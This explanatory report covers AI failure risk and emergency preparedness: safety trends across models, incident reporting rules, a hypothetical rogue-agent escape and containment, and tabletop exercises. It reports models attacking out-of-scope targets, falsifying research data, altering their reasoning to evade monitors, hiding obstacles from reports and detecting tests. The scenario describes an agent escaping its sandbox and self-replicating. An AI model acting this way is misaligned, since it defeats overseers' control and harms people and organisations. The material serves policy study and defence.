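The cumulative formula also assumes that systems fail independently, which is unlikely when developers use similar data, training methods and monitors. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the standard methods have a hidden flaw, and that each system's risk of failure is 41% if the flaw exists and 1% if it doesn't. Each system's overall risk is still 5%, but the chance of at least one failure in ten systems falls from 40% to 19%, because the failures would mostly happen together.

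With these figures, a first failure would raise the probability that the methods are flawed from 10% to 82%. If nobody changed the methods, the next system's risk of failure would rise from 5% to 34%. A shared flaw makes a first failure less likely but a second one much more likely. Finding the flaw would reverse this increase in risk, since one repair could make every later system safer. The chance that a rebuilt system fails therefore depends heavily on what its developer changes first.

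### Are newer models safer?

Comparing successive models gives some direct evidence of whether developers are learning. On 28 September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions in simulated security tests more often than the company's earlier models. The tests gave each model a difficult hacking task with a limited set of permitted targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs Astra completed an attack on outside software that nobody had asked it to touch, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so, though Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* notes that AISI tested it less.

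Before Astra's public release, AISI tested it in simulation with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. No real system was at risk. Astra often asked for permission and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. It may also have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation, but that doesn't settle whether it would behave better in reality. According to Transformer, AISI observed that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before overstepping their limits.

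The wording of the task made a large difference. In an earlier round of the evaluation, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Developers can't count on every customer to write such clear instructions.

In OpenAI's own tests, the newer model, Astra, mostly did better than Sol. One test gave the models extremely hard hacking problems, along with an easier target that was off limits. Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff in simulation, and flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The table includes tests by AISI and by Apollo Research,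 an outside evaluator.

| Measure | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed an out-of-scope attack in simulation | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacked a planted, off-limits target | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Received a serious flag in simulated coding work | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
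| Falsified data in a research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Changed its written reasoning when told to | OpenAI | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Showed awareness of a possible test in coding work | OpenAI | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The first two rows point in opposite directions, though both concern hacking beyond the permitted targets. OpenAI's test covers only two planted services, and the company warns that a score of zero does not show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face break-in and says it did not train Astra on copies of the incident. So Astra may have improved, but only in a narrow range of situations.

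The last two rows make all the others harder to trust. Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, and a model that can control that reasoning can leave out signs of misconduct. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to. Apollo Research found signs that Astra had detected it was being tested in at least 41% of samples, and concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* objects more generally to calling a model "aligned" because it does well on everyday tasks. Those tasks reveal little about what a model would do with much more power.

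Later models did not continue the improvement. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it proved more deceptive than its predecessor. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a likely reason. OpenAI had made the model less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to OpenAI's assessment, quoted by thezvi. But it more often left known obstacles out of its reports, showed more awareness of tests and was better at evading some monitors.

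Protection against misuse has improved. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets past a model's safety rules on many kinds of request. Several model generations later, they needed hours, but they still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

Meanwhile the possible damage grew. In December 2026 AISI published results from a simulated company network with strong defences, described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never took control of the network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, at median costs of $429 and $168 respectively. The results show that a misbehaving Astra could do much more than a misbehaving Sol. They don't show that the Astra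 models could break into any well-defended company, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended.

*Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as calling the model its best aligned so far "by a significant margin". But Anthropic also thought the model probably posed a greater alignment-related risk than any it had released before, because a more capable system can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

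Wider use can cancel out a lower rate of misbehaviour too. Suppose each task has a one in a million chance of causing a major failure. After a million tasks, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. If a successor is half as likely to cause one on each task but people give it three times as many tasks, the chance rises to 78%. A model's p therefore depends on how people use it as well as how well its developer trained it.

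### Why incident counts are a poor guide

Databases of AI incidents may be no better than tests as a source of base rates, because most of them collect news reports, so they count what journalists cover, and their criteria can be broad. The incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry that records the launch of a model. A researcher who counted every entry as a failure would include this launch, although nobody had reported any harm from it, according to the entry's AI-generated explanation.

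Even a perfect list of failures can't give a failure rate, because it doesn't include how many systems or tasks could have failed. If reported incidents double while use triples, the risk per use has fallen by a third, even though the list is longer. More reporting can also lengthen the list when the risk has not changed. OpenAI warned more than 100 organisations about its agents, which a database could count as one incident or more than a hundred, depending on its rules. Many of the events would have stayed unknown if the company had not looked for them.

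AISI's report on its own incident is more useful because it gives the number of attempts. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs (8%) an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for almost all of the 10, so the average doesn't describe any one model well, and one challenge isn't enough to estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Airlines can report fatal accidents per million flights because they know how many flights took off. AI companies know how many tasks their models perform, so they could publish similar rates if they agreed on what to count.

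### A decade of new models

If the lead on Epoch AI's general index keeps changing as often as it has since 2024, about 70 models will hold it over the next decade. If each had a 5% chance of causing a major failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 97%. At 1% per model it would be about 50%, and at 0.5% it would be 30%. To keep it below 10%, the average risk would have to be about 0.15%, or one model in 660. These totals would be lower if the models shared flaws, because their failures would be correlated, and higher if less prominent models were also counted.

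The mixed results from Sol and Astra don't support the assumption that risk halves with every model, and the regressions in GPT-6.1 Astra count against it. So a second major failure within ten years is more likely than not unless the average risk per model is already below about 1%. The record is still too short to show that it is. Under Laplace's rule, the estimated risk would reach 1% only after 98 comparable models in a row without a major failure, which would take about 14 years at the recent pace.

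## What plans exist for an AI emergency?

If a second major failure within ten years is more likely than not, someone will probably have to manage one. Several governments have started planning for AI emergencies, mostly since 2025. This section follows a hypothetical incident from start to finish to show how much their plans would help.

A Californian company is testing a new frontier model. At 1 a.m. on Monday, an AI agent finds a working password in an old log file, leaves its sandbox and copies the model's weights to an Irish server rented with a stolen credit card. Nobody told it to do this. The copy rents more servers, some of them in China, and starts more copies. On Tuesday evening, one of these disables an Irish hospital group's computers while searching for more computing power. The company can switch off the original but not the copies, so this is a loss of control.

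### Detection

On Monday morning, only the developer can notice the escape. The most detailed official advice on what it should watch for is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published these ten voluntary practices on 16 October with two security agencies. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. NIST tells developers to pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights.

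National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the advice on monitoring. Developers should monitor the model's reasoning, the software around it and the network, and keep agents away from the logs. They should also plant *canaries*, decoys that raise an alarm when an escaped agent accesses them. A canary on the company's network might have detected the agent within minutes.

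Detecting an AI failure can take months. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October.

Nobody outside the company has a reliable way to find out sooner. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), RAND's main study of such incidents, found that detection depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. An employee could warn the government, but would need to know whom to call. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a company's AI speeds up its research tenfold until nobody can control the process. Some employees see a threat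 to national security but do not know which official to contact. Both studies recommend clearer channels for such warnings, and the RAND study also recommends legal protection for whistleblowers.

### Reporting

In the invented incident, staff discover the transfer at noon on Monday. How soon they must tell a government depends on where they operate and what has happened so far. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the deadlines in Europe and two American states. The last column of the table adds a hypothetical count of the copies running by each deadline, assuming one copy at noon on Monday and a doubling every 12 hours.

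| Rule | What triggers it | Deadline | Copies by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 4 |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 16 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | 64 |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 1,024 |

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. Before the hospital's computers fail, the company could argue that nobody is in imminent danger and that the law's ordinary 15-day deadline applies. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, so it wouldn't cover an escape in December 2026. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Its code of practice is voluntary, but a company that doesn't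 sign must show in some other way that it meets those obligations.

These deadlines run from the moment a company learns of an incident, so they do nothing to shorten the months that discovery may take.

The US government has moved towards a national rule on disclosing AI incidents. In October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Hoefer reports that the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. Until Congress or an agency makes the demand a binding rule, it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it.

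Reports are useful only if everyone counts the same things. NIST defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set, even if no outsider is harmed. The invented escape qualifies. If a hacker had tricked the agent into escaping by hiding instructions in a web page, NIST would not treat the agent's actions as the main cause of a control incident, although the copies would be just as hard to stop. NIST also defines *near-misses* as events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one, and it invites companies to share them.

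Companies have a reason to say as little as possible about an incident. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what engineers knew, and when, would help prevent the next incident but would also help anyone suing the company. To ease the fear of lawsuits, the EU code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Even a prompt report doesn't put anyone in charge. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, writes that "reporting is not response" and says no federal plan governs what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a workshop presentation, similarly treats formally notifying a government body as a separate job from dealing with the incident. If the company reports the escape to California's emergency office on Tuesday, the office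 will know about the copies but will have no way to switch them off.

### Deciding that it is an emergency

By Wednesday morning, roughly 16 copies of the AI exist and one hospital group is crippled. Officials could treat this as an ordinary cyberattack, which police and security agencies handle every week, or as an emergency that justifies drastic measures. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and developers' own safety rules set no common threshold.

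Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations to the US government in 2024, including formal plans with agreed triggers. The table compares five of them with the situation in late 2026.

| Recommended in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A hotline staffed by people who understand AI emergencies | The White House task force is designing a reporting process |
| Auditors inside AI companies | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators |
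| Formal plans for particular scenarios | Voluntary practices for companies |
| Regular emergency drills | NIST advises companies to run them |
| Rapid warnings between countries | The US and China have agreed to set up a channel |

Much of this followed the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for adding AI to existing incident-response plans (Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*). NIST then held a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. NIST now plans to revise its main incident-response guide, perhaps with a separate part on AI systems that cause harm without any attacker, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Workshop participants warned that agents may fail faster than people can react.

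Nearly all the progress so far consists of advice to companies, and no named official has a duty to act. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 American specialists, who thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years. The survey ended in February 2025, before the incidents of 2026, so the same people might answer differently today.

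China has gone further on paper. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Under the country's Emergency Response Law, officials handle every kind of emergency in four phases:

1. Prevention and preparedness
2. Monitoring and early warning
3. Response and rescue
4. Recovery and reconstruction

In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. A Chinese official facing the invented escape would therefore have a scale for rating it and a familiar chain of command. But Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes is still underdeveloped. They want regulators to make developers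 commit in advance to specific precautions for each level of dangerous capability.

Few countries have a full set of arrangements for an AI emergency. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. It looked for relatively stable arrangements, which is a looser standard than having a plan that works.

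| Arrangement | Countries that have it |
|---|---|
| Monitoring for signs of risk | 16 of 24 |
| Emergency response, recovery and review | About 40% |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | 7 of 24 |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near-misses | 6 of 24 |
| Control over how AI is deployed | 5 of 24 |

The 13 high-income countries were better prepared overall than the other 11. The assessment leaves out military uses of AI, would miss any secret government plans, and ended before the American measures of October. Even so, the pattern fits the invented incident, since more countries could notice a problem than could do much about it.

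### Containment

The company can switch off the original model and cancel the stolen password within minutes. NIST advises developers to pause similar agents too, in case the same fault affects them. Cloud companies can close the accounts that the copies opened, and police can ask a court for permission to seize servers. The US government can get a company to suspend a product, as it did in June 2026, and the European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market. Neither power would affect copies already running on somebody else's machines.

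ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explains that unplugging an AI agent, the usual remedy for a hacked computer, may not be enough. An agent can use many tools and services at once, so responders also have to find and revoke every permission it holds. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations may also shut down far more than they need to if they can't see how far an incident has spread.

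The most systematic guide to larger measures is *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), by Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University. It begins by separating cases in which regaining control would be *extremely costly* from those in which it would be *impossible*. Only the costly cases call for a response plan, because by definition no plan could succeed in the others. For impossible cases, people can prepare beforehand so that regaining control becomes extremely costly instead of impossible.

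He then divides the costly cases by cause. In an *adversarial* case, an AI system deliberately works against human control and adapts to whatever people try, so he says officials should escalate step by step. In an *accidental* case, people lose control although no system is working against them, for example when many trading systems react to one another faster than people can follow. For these cases he recommends automatic *circuit-breakers* like those on American stock exchanges, which normally stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. The measures he recommends also depend on how severe the case is.

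| Class | Adversarial case | Accidental case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI used against the rogue system | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human approval |
| 1 | Shutting down networks, denying access to computing power | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and factories, accepting catastrophic damage | Shutdowns and disconnections across several countries |

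The invented escape looks adversarial and would start in Class 0. If copies kept appearing, officials might consider a Class 1 measure such as disconnecting whole data centres, which would cut off thousands of innocent customers. To do this, the US president could try to use the Communications Act of 1934, which allows the president to close communications facilities when there is a war or a threat of one, but it would be hard to argue that 16 copies of a chatbot meet that threshold. A law written for AI emergencies could set a lower threshold and a time limit.

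Some arithmetic helps with the decision itself. Let p be the chance that the copies will spread out of control unless officials act, L the damage if they do, e the share of that damage that a shutdown would prevent, and C the cost of the shutdown. Shutting down is worthwhile when

p > C ÷ (e × L)

Suppose the shutdown would cost $5 billion and prevent half of the $100 billion loss expected if the copies spread. Officials should order it if they think the chance of spread is more than 10%. If good backups at hospitals and banks cut the cost of the shutdown to $1 billion, a chance above 2% would be enough. Gruetzemacher makes the same argument without numbers, saying that leaders who know a shutdown will do manageable harm are more likely to authorise one in time.

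His framework is weak in the first hours because it leaves aside detection and verification. Officials have to know what they are dealing with before they can choose between the two columns. On Wednesday the company may not know whether its agent was pursuing a goal of its own or had reached a chain of badly secured servers by accident. Circuit-breakers are the safer first choice in that situation because people can easily reset them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

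Gruetzemacher adds a second step after containment, *threat neutralisation*, which means removing the danger before anyone lifts the restrictions. This step is needed because an adversarial system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices. If one copy survived and the number doubled every 12 hours after officials reconnected the network, there would be 16 copies two days later.

### Last resorts

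If copies of a rogue AI spread around the world and every smaller measure failed, governments would have only desperate options. Gruetzemacher cites a 2025 analysis by Michael Vermeer of RAND that examines three: releasing a specialised AI to fight the rogue one, shutting down the internet, and setting off nuclear weapons high above the Earth.

The specialised AI would do the least physical damage, but its makers would be releasing a second powerful system in the hope of controlling it better than the first. Shutting down the internet would be hard because no single organisation runs it. A shutdown would also disrupt payments, food deliveries and the emergency response, and a copy of the first AI could keep running in a working data centre without a connection.

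A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. In 1962 an American test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. A pulse strong enough to disable data centres could also disable hospitals and water pumps, and a country beneath it might think it was under nuclear attack. Gruetzemacher warns that losing electricity could threaten the lives of billions of people. Measures like these make sense only if the alternative is extinction or something close to it, and officials would probably have to make that judgement on very poor evidence.

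Better preparation would make such a choice less likely. Gruetzemacher suggests building power stations with physical switches that only people can operate, and robots that obey only commands signed with a cryptographic key that people hold. Even a very intelligent system would find it hard to get around well-made encryption. It would have to try persuading a keyholder instead, and the attempt might fail or expose the system.

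### Copies in other countries

Some of the copies in the invented incident are in China, where American officials have no authority. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and China's State Council confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, neither of which defines an incident. The two governments also agreed to hold a regular dialogue, with a meeting by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

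In November, a direct line between the US and China for serious incidents still seemed to be a plan. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed setting one up among the aims of the talks before he travelled to China with President Trump. Afterwards, Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement didn't appear in any written statement. The agreement wouldn't help an American official who urgently needed someone in Beijing to close a cloud account.

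Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, argues that governments should settle such matters before a crisis. It finds that crises rarely produce new institutions and more often bring existing plans into use. Its example is the Kigali Amendment, a treaty amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are gases used in refrigeration that warm the climate. The United States had a full draft ready years before other countries were willing to accept one, so governments could adopt the amendment fairly quickly when those countries agreed in 2016.

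An AI agreement of this kind would need fixed core obligations, optional parts to suit different emergencies, and enforcement by existing bodies. Chatham House also recommends that each country pass emergency powers that take effect automatically when a defined trigger occurs. Officials could then demand data from companies and temporarily restrict the use of a system, under court supervision. Specialist teams from allied countries' AI safety institutes would help them work out what was happening.

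With such an agreement in place, Irish and American officials could act on Tuesday night instead of spending Wednesday looking for the right law. But someone has to write the triggers years in advance. The escape would have met a trigger such as "an AI system copies itself to servers outside its developer's control" before anyone reached the hospital, but a harmless research project might meet it too. A trigger that required deaths would come too late. Chatham House accepts that governments may not use even a good draft if they lack the political will. The rapid-response teams it proposes would consist of allies, so they could do little about copies in China.

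### Telling the public

On Wednesday, people in Ireland know that the hospital's computers are down and have heard rumours about AI. The hospital can tell patients what has happened to their appointments, the company can publish whatever its lawyers approve, and each government can give its own account, but nobody is responsible for making these accounts consistent.

NIST advises developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent broke into, including those it only passed through to reach others. Without that notice, the owner of a small web server in Ireland may not know that a copy of the agent is running on it. But an early public warning that describes the escape route in detail could help other attackers until companies have closed it.

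Chatham House recommends that allied governments investigate together and announce jointly who or what was responsible, as Britain and the EU did over a Russian cyber threat in December 2024. An explanation from several governments is harder to dismiss as one country's propaganda. Chatham House contrasts this with COVID-19, when disputes about the virus's origin fed conspiracy theories.

### Investigation

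In the hopeful version of the story, responders have shut down every copy they can find by Friday. Someone then has to work out why the agent escaped. At present, the company itself does this, perhaps with outside researchers it chooses. OpenAI investigated this way after the intrusion at Hugging Face, and it also chose the narrow period that the outside researchers examined.

NIST tells developers to preserve the model's weights, earlier saved versions, network logs, and records of actions the agent attempted but its safeguards rejected. The logs should show the time of each action and be difficult to tamper with. When developers use AI to analyse the evidence, they should have people verify the key facts and should cross-check them with models from a different family, since a model from the same family might share the faults of the one under investigation.

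Preserving evidence matters more for AI than for most machines. ExecutiveGov notes that an AI system may respond differently each time, so investigators may not be able to reproduce an incident. In the invented case, if the company had wiped the original server on Monday afternoon as a precaution, it might have destroyed the only record of why the agent searched for passwords.

National Law Review suggests that companies have their lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, so that the findings stay confidential in court. That is sensible for each company, but it could keep the most useful lessons from everyone else. The United States has a better arrangement for aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes independently, and although airlines can still be sued, people suing for damages can't use the board's reports as evidence. Congress could give a similar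 board access to AI companies' records after a serious incident.

### Permission to restart

The company wants to resume testing the following Monday. In the United States it doesn't need anyone's permission, unless a court or an agency has imposed a special restriction. NIST's advice on restarting is detailed but leaves the decision to the developer. The company should rebuild its systems from versions it knows to be clean, check that every monitor and shutdown mechanism works, and write down what risk it has accepted. If an agent misbehaved during training, the developer also has to avoid teaching the model to hide such behaviour better.

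NIST suggests replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have stopped it. A written restart condition could specify how many replays are enough. If 300 independent replays produce no escapes, the company can be about 95% confident that the escape rate under those conditions is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 replays without an escape. These replays would cost little compared with training the model, but they would provide little evidence about escape routes that the agent didn't use the first time. A model that detects it is being tested may also behave better than it would in real use.

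An outsider should check that the company has met its conditions for restarting, because the company loses money every day it waits. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, could provide that outsider. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company could restart over the objections of an auditor without legal powers.

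A stronger rule would require an independent body to approve the restart after any incident above a certain severity, as aviation regulators did before the Boeing 737 MAX flew again. Officials would have to write the conditions for restarting before the next incident. Otherwise the company and the regulator would negotiate them under pressure from customers, investors and rivals still operating. The regulator would also need a deadline for its decision, because a pause that could last indefinitely would give companies another reason not to report incidents.

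### Planning for more than one failure

If failures are likely to recur, an emergency plan should make the next one easier to handle, as well as get the hospital's computers working again. Investigators need to keep evidence in a form that others can compare, so that when a second company's agent finds a password in a log file, the company already knows how the first escape happened. Restart conditions should apply to any developer with the same weakness, even if its own agents haven't escaped yet. The hospital also needs to be able to treat patients without its computers, whatever causes the next outage.

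In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (RAND, July 2026), Brian Jackson argues that this last kind of preparation, resilience, is a competitive advantage as well as a safety measure. He starts from Perrow's idea of normal accidents and expects damaging AI incidents to become a regular part of life. If they do, he argues, the country that develops advanced AI first won't necessarily gain the most from it, because the gain depends on the benefits over many years minus the losses from accidents.

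An example with invented figures illustrates Jackson's argument. One country adopts advanced AI at once, gains 100 a year and loses 40 a year to accidents, which leaves 60. Another prepares for two years, then gains 100 a year and loses only 15, which leaves 85. The second country's total gain overtakes the first's after 6.8 years. If the two countries lost only 15 and 10 a year to accidents, this would take 36 years. The argument is therefore strongest if AI accidents are frequent and expensive, and Jackson says that resilience matters more as the risks become more severe.

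Resilience could make it easier to keep racing. If people can cope with the damage, developers and governments have less reason to stop causing it. In the game with two developers, if better backups reduced each one's loss in a disaster from 1,200 to 300, both would build instead of stopping.

A bystander who gains nothing from AI would still suffer the same loss in a disaster. With resilience, both developers build, the chance of a disaster is 19%, and the bystander's expected loss is 57. Without resilience, the expected loss is zero if the developers stop and 228 if they build anyway. Resilience is therefore better for the bystander if there is more than a 25% chance that the developers would build without it. The record of past technologies suggests that the chance is much higher, so on these figures resilience is worth having even for people who would rather nobody built.

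That conclusion holds only for damage people can recover from. Spare generators and paper records wouldn't help against a system that could kill everyone, but having them might still make somebody confident enough to build it. Jackson limits his argument to futures between great abundance and catastrophe, where countries survive their accidents and keep competing.

The effect also depends on what people prepare for. Measures such as insurance or quick repairs to AI systems make it easier to carry on after an accident, while others, such as training nurses to work from paper charts, make it easier to do without AI. In the version of the game where a developer loses 100 by being left behind, an agreement to stop collapsed once each developer lost 30 by going without the new system. If hospitals and offices could manage well enough without AI to bring that loss below 20, neither developer would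 gain by breaking the agreement.

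## What do drills and red-team exercises show?

An emergency plan may call for an official in Dublin to phone a developer in California and get escaped copies of a model shut down within an hour. Only by testing the plan can people learn whether the phone number works and whether the person who answers can order a shutdown.

In a *tabletop exercise*, officials or staff talk through an invented emergency and say what they would do. This is inexpensive and exposes disagreements and gaps, such as two agencies that each expect the other to take charge. But when a director says "we would stop the training run," the exercise shows only that she would give the order, without testing whether it would be carried out.

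In a *live drill*, people carry out the task. For example, an engineer woken at 3 a.m. has to stop an actual training run while somebody times it. A drill can uncover expired passwords and switches that don't work, but only in the procedure people rehearse.

In a *red-team exercise*, a team deliberately looks for ways a system or organisation can fail. The team may find weaknesses that nobody thought to write into a scenario. Finding none means little unless the team was skilled and had enough time.

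Before one of OpenAI's models got around its internet restrictions in September 2026, a tabletop exercise might have shown that staff were unsure when to stop a run, a live drill would probably have shown that the automatic stop was broken, and a red team might have found the gap in the restrictions.

### Designing a tabletop exercise

The designers of an exercise begin with an objective, preferably a question to which the answer could be no. For the invented escape to an Irish server, they might ask whether the developer and the Irish and American governments can agree within two hours to disconnect a data centre. An objective such as "raise awareness of AI risk" is not useful because nobody can fail to meet it.

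They then write a scenario that forces this decision and give each participant a role. People should usually play their own jobs, though it helps to include deputies because they may be on duty when a real emergency begins. A facilitator releases new information at set times, in updates that planners call *injects*.

| Exercise time | New information | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The developer reports that its model has copied itself to Ireland | Who leads the response? |
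| 0:30 | An Irish hospital group's computers fail | Is this a national emergency? |
| 1:00 | There are now 16 copies, and disconnecting the data centre would cut off 4,000 customers | Should officials disconnect it? |
| 1:30 | Some copies are in China, and a journalist has heard about them | Whom do they call in Beijing, and what do they tell the public? |

Somebody has to make each decision before the next inject (a new development in the scenario). If a participant says "we would consult our partners", the facilitator asks who would call whom. A note-taker records when people make decisions and what they need to know but can't find out.

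The group reviews these notes straight afterwards and plans how to fix the problems. The US government's standard guidance on exercises calls for an improvement plan that gives each corrective action an owner and a completion date. For example, a plan could make the duty officer at Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre responsible for having a working night-time phone number for every frontier developer by 31 March. This is better than "Improve communication with industry" because it gives someone a specific task, which anyone could check by dialling the numbers.

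### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND's "Day After AGI" sessions are probably the best-documented tabletop exercises on AI emergencies. Each simulates a meeting of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, in which cabinet-level officials decide what to recommend to the president. Ten to 16 people take part for two hours, without preparation, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. RAND sets the crisis 12 to 18 months in the future and presents it in two turns, the second usually worse than the first.

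In a post on the series, Girven reported that RAND had run 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. That works out to about 13 people per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of an exercise about an AI-driven cyberattack, the scenario closest to the Irish example. The sessions began in spring 2025. In the first turn, an attack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, participants learn that the attack was carried out by AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading worldwide and have started taking over factories.

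Participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further moves around Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. A government could hardly do both at once, so participants also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

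All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines without shutting down everything else, but doubted that the government could do this. They also wanted backups for essential services, a private channel to Beijing and a way to attack the rogue agents. Proposed attacks ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed what to tell the public but could not agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous robots.

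Only one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the communications networks needed to coordinate any of this. That is a good reason to repeat an exercise with different people. If a quarter of groups would notice a particular problem, there is a 75% chance that a single group misses it, but only about a 6% chance that ten groups all miss it (0.75¹⁰).

The difficulty of identifying an attacker turned out to be realistic. After Hugging Face disclosed its break-in in July 2026, OpenAI took five days to come forward. No government had to choose between confronting China and asking for its help, but officials would have had little evidence in that time of who was responsible.

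The sessions are weaker evidence of what the US government would do. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts and 17 were current or former officials. One session consisted of 11 analysts, nine of them junior, and one person with government experience. RAND also gave participants a set of possible actions to discuss, so some of the agreement between groups may come from those suggestions.

Smith and colleagues list capabilities and plans worth developing, but no organisation has to deliver any of them by a given date. RAND can't give orders to the government, so officials who take part would have to assign the work and set the deadlines themselves. RAND plans to rerun the scenario with changes, perhaps giving some groups a way to identify the attacker quickly. If it assigned groups to the two versions at random, it could test whether that ability improves their decisions.

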